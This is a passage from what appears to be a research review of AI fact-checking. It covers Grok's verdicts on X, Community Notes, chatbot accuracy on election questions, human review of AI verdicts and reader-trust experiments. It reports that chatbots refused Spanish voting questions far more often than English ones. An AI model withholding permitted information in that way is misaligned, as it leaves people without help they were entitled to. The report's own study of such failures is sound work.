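Asking again sometimes produces the opposite verdict. Grok called 233 of the posts true in one answer and false in another. Most posts had only one clear verdict. At most 4,530 had two or more, so at least 5 per cent of the posts with multiple clear verdicts received contradictory ones. New evidence may explain some of the changes.

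Readers often had no way to check Grok's answers, only 30.4 per cent of which named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave only a verdict. A phrase such as "reports confirm" can make an unsupported answer sound well researched. In June 2025, NewsGuard found that Perplexity's account on X had cited "multiple credible reports" for a false claim that China was flying military aid to Iran. Grok's account also called the claim true. When NewsGuard put the claim to 11 chatbots six days after it first appeared, six repeated it as fact.

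### How many doubted posts are true

Leaving aside mixed answers and refusals, Grok judged 51.4 per cent of 19,042 posts true. Wack and Warren conclude that when people doubt a post enough to ask about it, the post is about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate. But some people who asked may not have been in doubt, because about a quarter of the queries seemed to be sarcastic or contained no real question. Excluding these queries raises the share judged true to 53.2 per cent.

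This conclusion depends on Grok's verdicts being right, or at least on its mistakes in both directions roughly cancelling out. The human coders checked only whether Claude had interpreted Grok's answers correctly. Nobody investigated the posts themselves, so Grok's verdicts cannot serve as ground truth.

As a partial check, Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model with web search 600 of the queried items, 200 for each of Grok's three main verdicts. They did not give it Grok's answers.

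| Grok's verdict | Perplexity: accurate | Perplexity: inaccurate | Perplexity: mixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 33 |

When Perplexity reached a clear judgement, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones, far more than if Grok's verdicts had been random. Grok judged 46.9 per cent of queries true when each query is counted separately. A rough correction using Perplexity as the reference raises this to 50.2 per cent, plus or minus about four points.

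But two chatbots can make the same mistake, as they did with the claim about military aid, so their agreement may overstate how often either is right. Perplexity was also given each post's text, date and author, but only a note that pictures or videos were attached, so it could not have spotted a doctored image by looking at it. These agreement rates do not contradict the 57.9 per cent for Grok-3, because Wack and Warren left out the cases that Perplexity found mixed or could not resolve. In the February version of Renault and colleagues, which used a broader comparison, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6 per cent one rated the post true and the other false.

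If roughly half of the posts people doubt are false, a "false" verdict from a chatbot is easier to trust than one from software that scans everything, because the people asking have already done some of the selecting that a pipeline would otherwise have to do. The checker in the earlier example had a precision of 32 per cent when 5 per cent of claims were false. Its precision would rise to about 90 per cent if half of them were false.

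### The shortage of "true" verdicts

Suppose people doubt the minister's burglary claim. A Community Notes contributor could write a note confirming the figure and linking to the statistics office's table, but X would not show it. Contributors label the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading, and X's code allows only notes with the first label to become helpful notes.

X stopped giving any status to confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often complained that the posts did not need them. It resumed later that year, but did not let these notes receive "helpful" status. X's documentation mentions a plan to allow that status.

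Contributors still write notes confirming that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of them on 1,557 of the posts that people had asked Grok about, or 27.3 per cent of all notes on the sampled posts. Raters marked these confirming notes "helpful" 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for notes that called a post misleading, but a higher rating alone would not satisfy the bridging algorithm. Across the whole programme in 2026, confirming notes did worse than notes that called a post misleading, with 54.6 per cent "helpful" ratings against 67.1 per cent.

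X displayed critical notes on 1.6 per cent of the posts that Grok had judged true, compared with 7.0 per cent of those it had judged false. An LLM classified the 171 critical notes on posts judged true. By its count, 57 per cent said the post's central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37 per cent objected only to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail, so Grok's verdict and the note could both be right.

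Professional fact-checkers can rate claims as true but seldom do. Wack and Warren analysed 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that 8 per cent were "true", or 11 per cent including "mostly true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1 per cent. The overall share fell from 13 per cent in 2015–2018 to 5 per cent in 2022–2024.

The main reason is probably how organisations choose claims. They have limited time and tend to spend it on claims that look false and could do harm. Wisconsin Watch is the exception. It gives yes-or-no answers to readers' questions, and 73.7 per cent of its verdicts are "true".

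Publishing few confirmations of true claims makes sense for each newsroom, but it leaves automated systems with few confirmed claims to match or learn from. VeriTaS had to generate most of its accurate claims for this reason. People who doubt accurate information also find little to reassure them, although a published confirmation can strengthen belief in a true claim. Grok does answer these people, but a quick "true" with no source is a poor substitute for a note that links to the evidence.

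### Chatbots on news and voting

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders usually test chatbots by asking their own questions. These are mostly ordinary questions about news or elections rather than specific claims to verify, but seeking information and checking claims overlap. In a poll reported in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, 43 per cent of American voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims.

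The newest broadcasters' study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and their journalists rated the answers. The study used 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), but all four assistants have changed since the test.

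Three tests from 2026 included questions about elections:

- Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results for the election questions.
- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 2,400 answers about voting in ten US states, 400 from each of six models.
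- Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. They collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races, and assessed a sample from October for errors about how to vote.

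| Test | Answers assessed | What counted as a fault | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News questions | Any significant issue | 45% |
| | | Sourcing problem | 31% |
| | | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Election questions | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| | | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | General questions in English about voting | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
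| | | Could mislead a voter | 12% |
| Gardner | Questions about how to vote | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| | | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as a fault. The 90 per cent figure includes biased answers and poor sources, and nearly two thirds of the election answers had no factual error. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, is describing this broader figure when it says the tools are "getting it wrong nearly every time". In the EBU study, Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* attributes this largely to poor sourcing. It also notes some improvement since a BBC test earlier in 2025.

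The two figures for answers that could mislead a voter are probably the most useful for judging harm. In Gardner's study, an error counted if it might cause someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of 5.9 per cent, about one answer in 17, is high when an error could stop someone from voting. ISD's figure is twice as high, but the two studies used different questions and raters, so the difference does not show that chatbots improved between September and October.

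Differences between services were larger. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to Gardner, Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors across all the study's questions.

Claude's result shows that a score on one task may reveal little about performance on another. An earlier Claude model with web search had the lowest error in the VeriTaS table, where it judged claims that someone else had already worded. Answering questions about voting requires knowing the current local rules, and a page that was correct at the last election may now be wrong.

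Refusals also varied by language. Gardner reports that chatbots responded to voting questions in Spanish with a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. If reliable information exists and the system would have given it to an English speaker, failing to give it in Spanish is a failure of service rather than useful caution.

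Incomplete answers can mislead without containing a false statement. *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and Google AI by States United, a group that works on US elections, found that accuracy was improving but that answers were often incomplete or inconsistent. According to CyberScoop, 88.9 per cent of ChatGPT's lists of candidates were incomplete. Checking each name on such a list would not reveal the missing ones.

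Bad sources caused many of the errors in a Washington Post test. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often relied on websites that had wrong information and seemed to be partly AI-written.

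One remedy is to give the chatbot a reliable source directly. According to a 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now receives voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. This should help with deadlines and polling places, but Schaul and Duncan found that such partnerships had not prevented significant errors in the voter guides.

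Test results may also differ from what a particular voter sees. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers are studying how chatbots answer different people. The researchers consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. A test that sends every question from the same account could miss differences between users.

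Chatbots also depend on journalists to settle new claims. After Full Fact published its articles on the false claims in its test, Grok and one Gemini model used those articles to answer correctly that some AI-generated images of Earth were not real. Two other Gemini models still got this wrong.

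## Studies of human review

Many fact-checking systems count on a person to catch what the software gets wrong. How well that works depends on when the person looks, what they can see and how much time they have. People can review a system's output in four main ways:

| Kind of review | What the reviewer needs | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | The claim, the draft and the evidence | Minutes for a note, often hours for an article | A busy reviewer may trust the draft |
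| Rating by a crowd | The post, the note and its links | A minute or so per rater, but often hours until enough people have rated | Raters may not open the links |
| Audit of a sample | A random sample of verdicts, each checked from scratch | Days or weeks | Errors outside the sample stay in place |
| Correction afterwards | A complaint or new evidence, and a record of what each verdict relied on | Anything from minutes to never | Readers have already seen the error |

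A system can combine these, as DiResta does by approving the election bot's notes before X's raters see them.

Reviewers can check a result most easily when they already know the subject. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a project that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. A reporter who interviewed the minister can spot a wrong burglary figure at a glance, but an editor who receives a finished verdict on an unfamiliar claim has to open the sources to check it, which takes much longer than trusting the verdict.

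### Spotting wrong verdicts

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Fact-checking software often makes correcting a verdict harder than accepting it, because a reviewer can approve a verdict with one click but has to do research to replace it.

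In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) directly tested over-reliance on fact-checking verdicts. They recruited 208 native English speakers online and showed each person eight claims from professional fact-checks. Each claim came with a verdict from a small Qwen model, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the model's level of certainty, and a third saw neither. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

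The model was wrong on half of the claims, so a person who approved every verdict would have been right half the time. The last column counts a decision as right if the person accepted a correct verdict or held back a wrong one.

| Explanation | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |
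| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| All groups | 73.4% | 35.7% | 68.9% |

People noticed many of the errors but still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The explanations made no reliable difference to how often people accepted the AI's verdict, though they did affect how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups.

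Warren and colleagues balanced high and low certainty scores across correct and incorrect verdicts, so the score gave no indication of whether the AI was right. It still influenced people, who accepted 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those with low certainty. A badly calibrated score can therefore lead to errors by the reviewer as well as the software.

Across all groups, 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence documents every time, and only three of the 208 opened neither. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside pages, between 10 and 28 per cent of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think more people opened the documents because they were in the same window, though their participants may also have taken the task more seriously. People who trusted the AI more tended to accept more of its verdicts and to use the evidence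 less.

The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. The documents were also easier to use than ordinary search results, because there were only two per claim and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. Because Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. A working editor would also have to judge the sources and notice if something important was missing.

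The results give a rough idea of what approval might achieve with a better system. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them right, and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. They accept 661 of the correct verdicts and 36 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 5 per cent of the verdicts they approve are wrong, roughly half the AI's error rate of 10 per cent. They also send back 303 verdicts for more research, including 239 that were right. In practice, reviewers might catch fewer errors, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

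In a small trial before their main experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, and found that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question because they wanted to study reliance on the AI. Only three people had taken part by then, but their behaviour suggests that an editor who wants an independent check could keep the original question and hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has answered.

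### Correct figures, misleading claims

Looking at the evidence helps reviewers less when the figures in a claim are right but the conclusion is wrong. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (August 2026), Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. The researchers had written the article and planted six claims in it. Three were correct, two were misleading and one could not be settled using the table.

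Participants used a browser extension with four tools: an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table viewer and a chart builder. The first two ran on GPT-4.1. On average, participants gave six verdicts in a 24-minute session, some on claims they had picked themselves. For 79 verdicts on the planted claims, the researchers could compare the participant's answer and the automatic checker's answer with their own.

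| Researchers' label | Verdicts | Automatic checker agreed | Person agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

People did slightly better than the checker overall, but they recognised only about half of the misleading claims. Most of the mistakes concerned one claim, which concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling because dramas had the highest average rating. Anyone who looked up the ratings would have found that the figure was correct. Stating only the average ratings would have avoided the error.

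People were also very confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7, so asking reviewers how confident they are might not reveal many of these mistakes. Confidence was lower, at 4.8, when they called a claim unverifiable.

Nine participants usually began with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, six began by hand, and four did both at once. On 55 occasions, a participant built a chart after running the automatic checker. But some participants found charts too difficult and had to use AI tools that they trusted less. Two checked one AI tool against the other, although both used the same model.

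All participants could use the AI, so the study can't show whether it helped or misled them. They were also young, well educated and used to working with data. Ordinary readers would probably find the misleading claims at least as hard.

### Reviewing a whole article

A complete fact-checking article takes much longer to review than a single verdict. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025) describes QRAFT, a system that writes such articles from a claim, verdict and evidence supplied by a fact-checker. One LLM collects useful facts and plans an outline, a second writes the draft, and a third acts as an editor. The editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages, then lists changes. They can repeat this up to five times.

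The researchers compared QRAFT with Storm, an existing system for writing long articles, and with GPT-4o-mini given a single prompt. They ran automatic tests on 1,227 claims. Professional fact-checkers then used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate articles about 12 climate claims, including the original professional articles, without knowing who or what had written each one.

| Measure | QRAFT | Single prompt | Storm | Professional |
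|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic: factual accuracy (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
| Automatic: citations not in the evidence | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% | – |
| LLM judge: use of evidence | 4.56 | 4.11 | 4.32 | – |
| Fact-checkers: use of evidence | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.29 | 4.79 |
| Fact-checkers: easy to follow | 4.16 | 3.91 | 3.50 | 4.66 |
| Fact-checkers: fit to publish | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 4.83 |

QRAFT led on six of the seven automatic measures, and the LLM judge preferred it on every aspect. The fact-checkers considered it barely more publishable than the single prompt and slightly worse at presenting evidence. With only 12 claims, these small differences between the AI systems could be chance, but the gap between all of them and the professional articles is much too large to be.

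The fact-checkers' main complaint was that QRAFT reported relevant facts without explaining what they meant for the claim. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels, but didn't connect it to the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. The articles also included details irrelevant to the verdict. Sahnan suggests in MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* (2026) that automatic measures only test whether an article's information matches a reference, while people also look for other things.

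The experts also doubted that such drafts would save much time, because a fact-checker would still have to compare every argument with its source. They estimated that this would take nearly as long as writing the article, but nobody timed it. They did find the drafts useful for ideas about structure. QRAFT used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now well out of date. Current models would probably write better articles, but a fact-checker would still have to check the sources.

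### What fact-checkers ask for

Before building QRAFT, Sahnan and colleagues interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations. All four worried that LLMs invent material. One had seen models make up arguments to fit a verdict even when the evidence clearly contradicted it. This is a particular danger for a system like QRAFT, which starts from a verdict that somebody else has chosen and may write a convincing article in its favour even if it is wrong. Another expert said that AI may miss the difference between what somebody said and what they meant.

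Fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine raised similar concerns in interviews for *From Trust to Truth* (2025), though the Ukrainians were more concerned about security. The German media representatives wanted to be able to understand and verify an AI's conclusions so that they could answer questions from the public about where a finding came from.

Fact-checkers want help with particular tasks. In *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, Liu, Das and colleagues (2023) held design sessions with 22 professional fact-checkers that produced 11 ideas, including tools for monitoring misinformation, preparing for false claims before they spread, spotting the fact-checker's own possible biases and writing reports together. Liu and colleagues blame the low use of earlier tools partly on researchers who simplified the job until software could do all of it, leaving out judgement and knowledge of the local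 context.

The experts who reviewed QRAFT's articles were open to software that writes full drafts if they could set their preferences and steer it at each step. This control would let a fact-checker reject a bad outline or a weak source before the software builds an article around it. It would also make the final review easier, because the fact-checker would already know much of the evidence.

### Letting a crowd revise the draft

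In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts after an experienced volunteer contributor flags a post. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies every collaborative note up to 5 May, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

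About 40 per cent of the written suggestions challenged a claim, 21 per cent were about whether the post needed a note at all, and 16 per cent asked for more context. Nearly half of the suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable statement. The system adopted 37.7 per cent of the criticisms of sources and 31.3 per cent of the editorial suggestions, but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

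On average, the last version of a note was rated higher than the first, and notes with more versions gained more, although many notes' ratings also fell between some versions. Suggestions that challenged a claim were among those linked to the largest gains, while suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating habits were linked to smaller gains.

Some of the improvement may not come from the suggestions. The system replaces badly rated notes more readily than well-rated ones, and some of the badly rated notes had probably drawn unusually harsh first raters. The raters also changed, since only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. X could test the effect of the suggestions by withholding them from a random half of revisions and having the same people rate the old and new versions. De and colleagues did not check whether the notes became more accurate.

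Only 1.8 per cent of these notes were rated helpful and shown publicly, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI-written notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. Because some posts had several versions of a note, the share of posts that got a helpful note may have been higher, but it was at most about 3 per cent. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, counting everyone who rated any of its versions, while the median AI note had 12 and the median human note had 23.

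The comparison is a little unfair to collaborative notes, because 76.5 per cent of the posts they covered had no other note and may have been harder to check or less widely seen. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that a revised note doesn't start with no ratings. This would save time, but X would need to avoid counting approval of an old version as approval of a new sentence that nobody had read.

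### Supervising large batches

Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks nearly all fact-checkers will soon supervise AI. In Caulfield (2026), *Manual fact-checking is over*, posted on 23 November, he describes giving an AI agent 82 photos from X and leaving it to work overnight. He read the results and judged them brilliant. He predicts that by the middle of 2027, every fact-checker will oversee a process in which AI does most of the work in batches.

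His examples are impressive. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox version came out in 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two singers met in about 2009. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph, taken on a film set in 2023, which showed him in different clothes.

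The agent did this without being able to read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images. Caulfield checked a couple of pictures for it by hand, which took about thirty seconds. He says the results still need human validation but save hours of work.

The post is good evidence that an agent can now find obscure and relevant evidence without help, but much weaker evidence of how often the agent is wrong. Caulfield built the agent, tuned it on a couple of hundred other items and judged the results himself, and he doesn't report an error count. Many of the photos were also old fakes or variations on them, which are easier to check if somebody has already investigated them.

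Even a perfect result would leave a fair amount of doubt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the standard formula for the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after *k* checks without a mistake:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

For 82 checks, this is 3.6 per cent. An agent with that error rate would make about three mistakes in a batch of 82. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a reviewer would need about 300 correct results in a row, drawn at random from the kind of work the agent will do.

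The supervisor is supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. Lijo has a simple model of how long a sensible person should spend looking for them. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it before publication and 600 minutes to deal with it afterwards. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above this threshold:

threshold = time to find an error / (cost after publication − cost before) = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85 per cent

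In this model, if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and 0.85 per cent of drafts will still be published with an error. If the AI improves and only 1 per cent of drafts contain an error, the reviewer needs less than a minute for each, but the share published with an error stays at 0.85 per cent. A better AI therefore saves time at first without making the published work more accurate.

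The reviewer also has to know how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer who believes that 1 per cent of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10 per cent will still spend less than a minute on each, and about 8.5 per cent of drafts will be published with an error. Someone who has just read dozens of excellent drafts could easily underestimate the error rate in this way.

Lijo tested whether AI reviewers check less when the model that drafted the text is described as more accurate. When the prompt made the drafting model sound ten times more accurate than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed errors in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the correct error rate. The experiment by Warren and colleagues gives some support for the same effect in people, because participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less.

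Supervisors may also get less practice at checking claims themselves. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 961 people in four groups. One group used an AI system that gave a verdict with evidence, one used a version that guided them through the evidence without a verdict, one searched for themselves, and one read unrelated news. The two AI groups gained the most accuracy at first. Ten days later, without the AI, they did no better on new claims than the news group, while the people who had searched for themselves still did much better.

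That comparison is not fully reliable because the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase instead of assigning people to all four groups at once. Results from a single session with members of the public may also tell us little about professionals with years of experience. The result is more worrying for newcomers, who might never learn the job if they only approve AI verdicts. A newsroom could have its staff check a random sample of each batch from scratch, which would give them practice and measure the agent's error rate.

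An independent test of Caulfield's agent would need several things:

1. Someone other than Caulfield should choose the photos at random from the posts that fact-checkers actually receive. The set should include genuine photos and new events, with the results for old fakes reported separately.
2. At least two experienced fact-checkers should examine each photo without seeing the agent's work, and a third should settle their disagreements.
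3. The fact-checkers should then compare every sentence the agent wrote with the page it cites. They should count wrong verdicts, unsupported statements and abstentions separately.
4. Other fact-checkers should handle similar photos with and without the agent while somebody records the time. Reviewers who don't know which method produced each result should then look for errors in what the fact-checkers approved.

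Expert answers will not be perfect either. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, experts agreed only moderately on whether claims were accurate (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). A fact-checker re-examined more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 per cent of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some were still in force. The test of Caulfield's agent should therefore allow reference answers to be revised in light of the agent's evidence, as long as the person deciding doesn't know which answer came from the agent.

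## Experiments on readers' beliefs and trust

Experiments on readers measure four outcomes, which can move separately:

- trust in the checker, whether that is a person or software
- belief in the claim that was checked
- discernment, which is how much more readers believe true items than false ones
- trust in accurate information generally, including items that nobody has checked

Suppose people read some true and some false headlines, and warnings appear on the false ones. These invented figures show two possible results:

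| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Warnings make people doubt everything | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Warnings make people doubt only the false headlines | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

Belief in false headlines falls by 15 points in both cases, but discernment improves in only one. Researchers who asked participants only about the false headlines could not distinguish the two cases.

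### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on discernment. It showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw whether ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, judged each headline likely to be true, and a third group could click to see its answer. A fourth group also saw fact-checks written by people.

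ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines: it called three true and four false, and it was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's accuracy at 52 per cent.

| Fact-checks | Change in belief discernment | Change in sharing discernment |
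|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Written by people | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

The overall changes for ChatGPT are all small enough to be chance, but its answers did affect how readers responded to some headlines. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.8. The first result comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, so both may depend heavily on the particular stories.

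People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were about 29 points more likely to believe headlines that it had correctly called false. They may have looked up headlines they already believed and then ignored the result, so this doesn't mean that the answers made them believe the headlines.

The comparison with human fact-checks doesn't show that readers respond better to people than to AI. The human fact-checks gave the right verdict in their first sentence and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT's were often vague or wrong. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human group in 2024, about a year after testing the others.

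### Newer models with web search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran the closest test with a newer model. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about each one. The chatbot, which used GPT-5.1 with web search, began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and was instructed to use at least three sources. One version used left-leaning news sites and the other right-leaning ones. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot judged 85 to 91 per cent of the false headlines and 80 to 91 per cent of the true ones correctly.

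| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. But calling a true headline false reduced trust in it about as much as calling it true increased it. By the first study's figures, a chatbot that always answered "true" or "false" would have to judge 51 per cent of true headlines correctly to avoid lowering average trust in them. GPT-5.1 easily passed that level, while ChatGPT 3.5 had correctly identified only three of 20 true headlines.

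The study was not an exact replication. It measured trust instead of yes-or-no belief, and it had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot. Some of the change in trust could come from participants rereading a headline or guessing what the researchers wanted. Neither would easily explain why trust rose after one verdict and fell after another.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also found that LLM fact-checks made beliefs more accurate. The effects were similar in size to those in studies of professional fact-checkers. The poor result from 2023 was therefore probably due more to ChatGPT's mistakes and vagueness than to readers rejecting AI fact-checks.

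### Why people trust AI and human checkers equally

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked as false. Participants saw an explanation that pointed to information contradicting the post, one that flagged suspicious wording, or one that gave no reason.

On average, people trusted the AI and the human checkers about equally. Liao and colleagues attribute this to two common assumptions whose effects can cancel out. People expect a machine to be objective and precise, which raises their trust, but also to lack human judgement, which lowers it. The experiment also had only about 49 people for each combination of checker and explanation, so it could have missed a modest difference.

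According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted AI more to scan posts for warning signs and humans more to piece together evidence. This presents developers with a trade-off, because people understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording, but the evidence-based explanations were also more likely to remind them that a machine lacks human judgement.

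Corrections on partisan subjects may work better when they are attributed to an AI. In an experiment by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor, described in the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that attacked one of the two main American parties, then a correction attributed to either human scientists or an AI. People found the false post more credible when it attacked the party they opposed, but this bias was weaker when the correction was attributed to an AI. Since every post was false and every correction was right, the experiment could not show whether people would also accept an AI's mistakes more readily.

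Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, found that warnings on false posts reduced trust among 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users, whether the warnings came from AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. AI warnings worked slightly better overall, most clearly among people who distrusted news organisations. Among people who trusted news organisations, AI warnings worked no better than the others. Horne cites earlier studies in which warnings from fact-checkers worked best, so AI's advantage is not settled.

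Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, tested fact-check labels with Republican users on a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels improved discernment, and AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers. The average effect of a label was small: a fall of 1.8 percentage points from 57.5 per cent.

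A chatbot can also lose its reputation for neutrality. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed one of their own misconceptions about economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when people had been told it was biased against their party. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, responses split along party lines when the checker was named as Grok, but not when it was named as Perplexity. People may therefore treat a particular chatbot as partisan even if they think AI in general is impartial.

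### Does boring output work?

The best evidence for plain wording comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after a conversation with GPT-4, whose instructions varied:

| Instructions to the model | Average fall in belief |
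|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence | 10.9 points |
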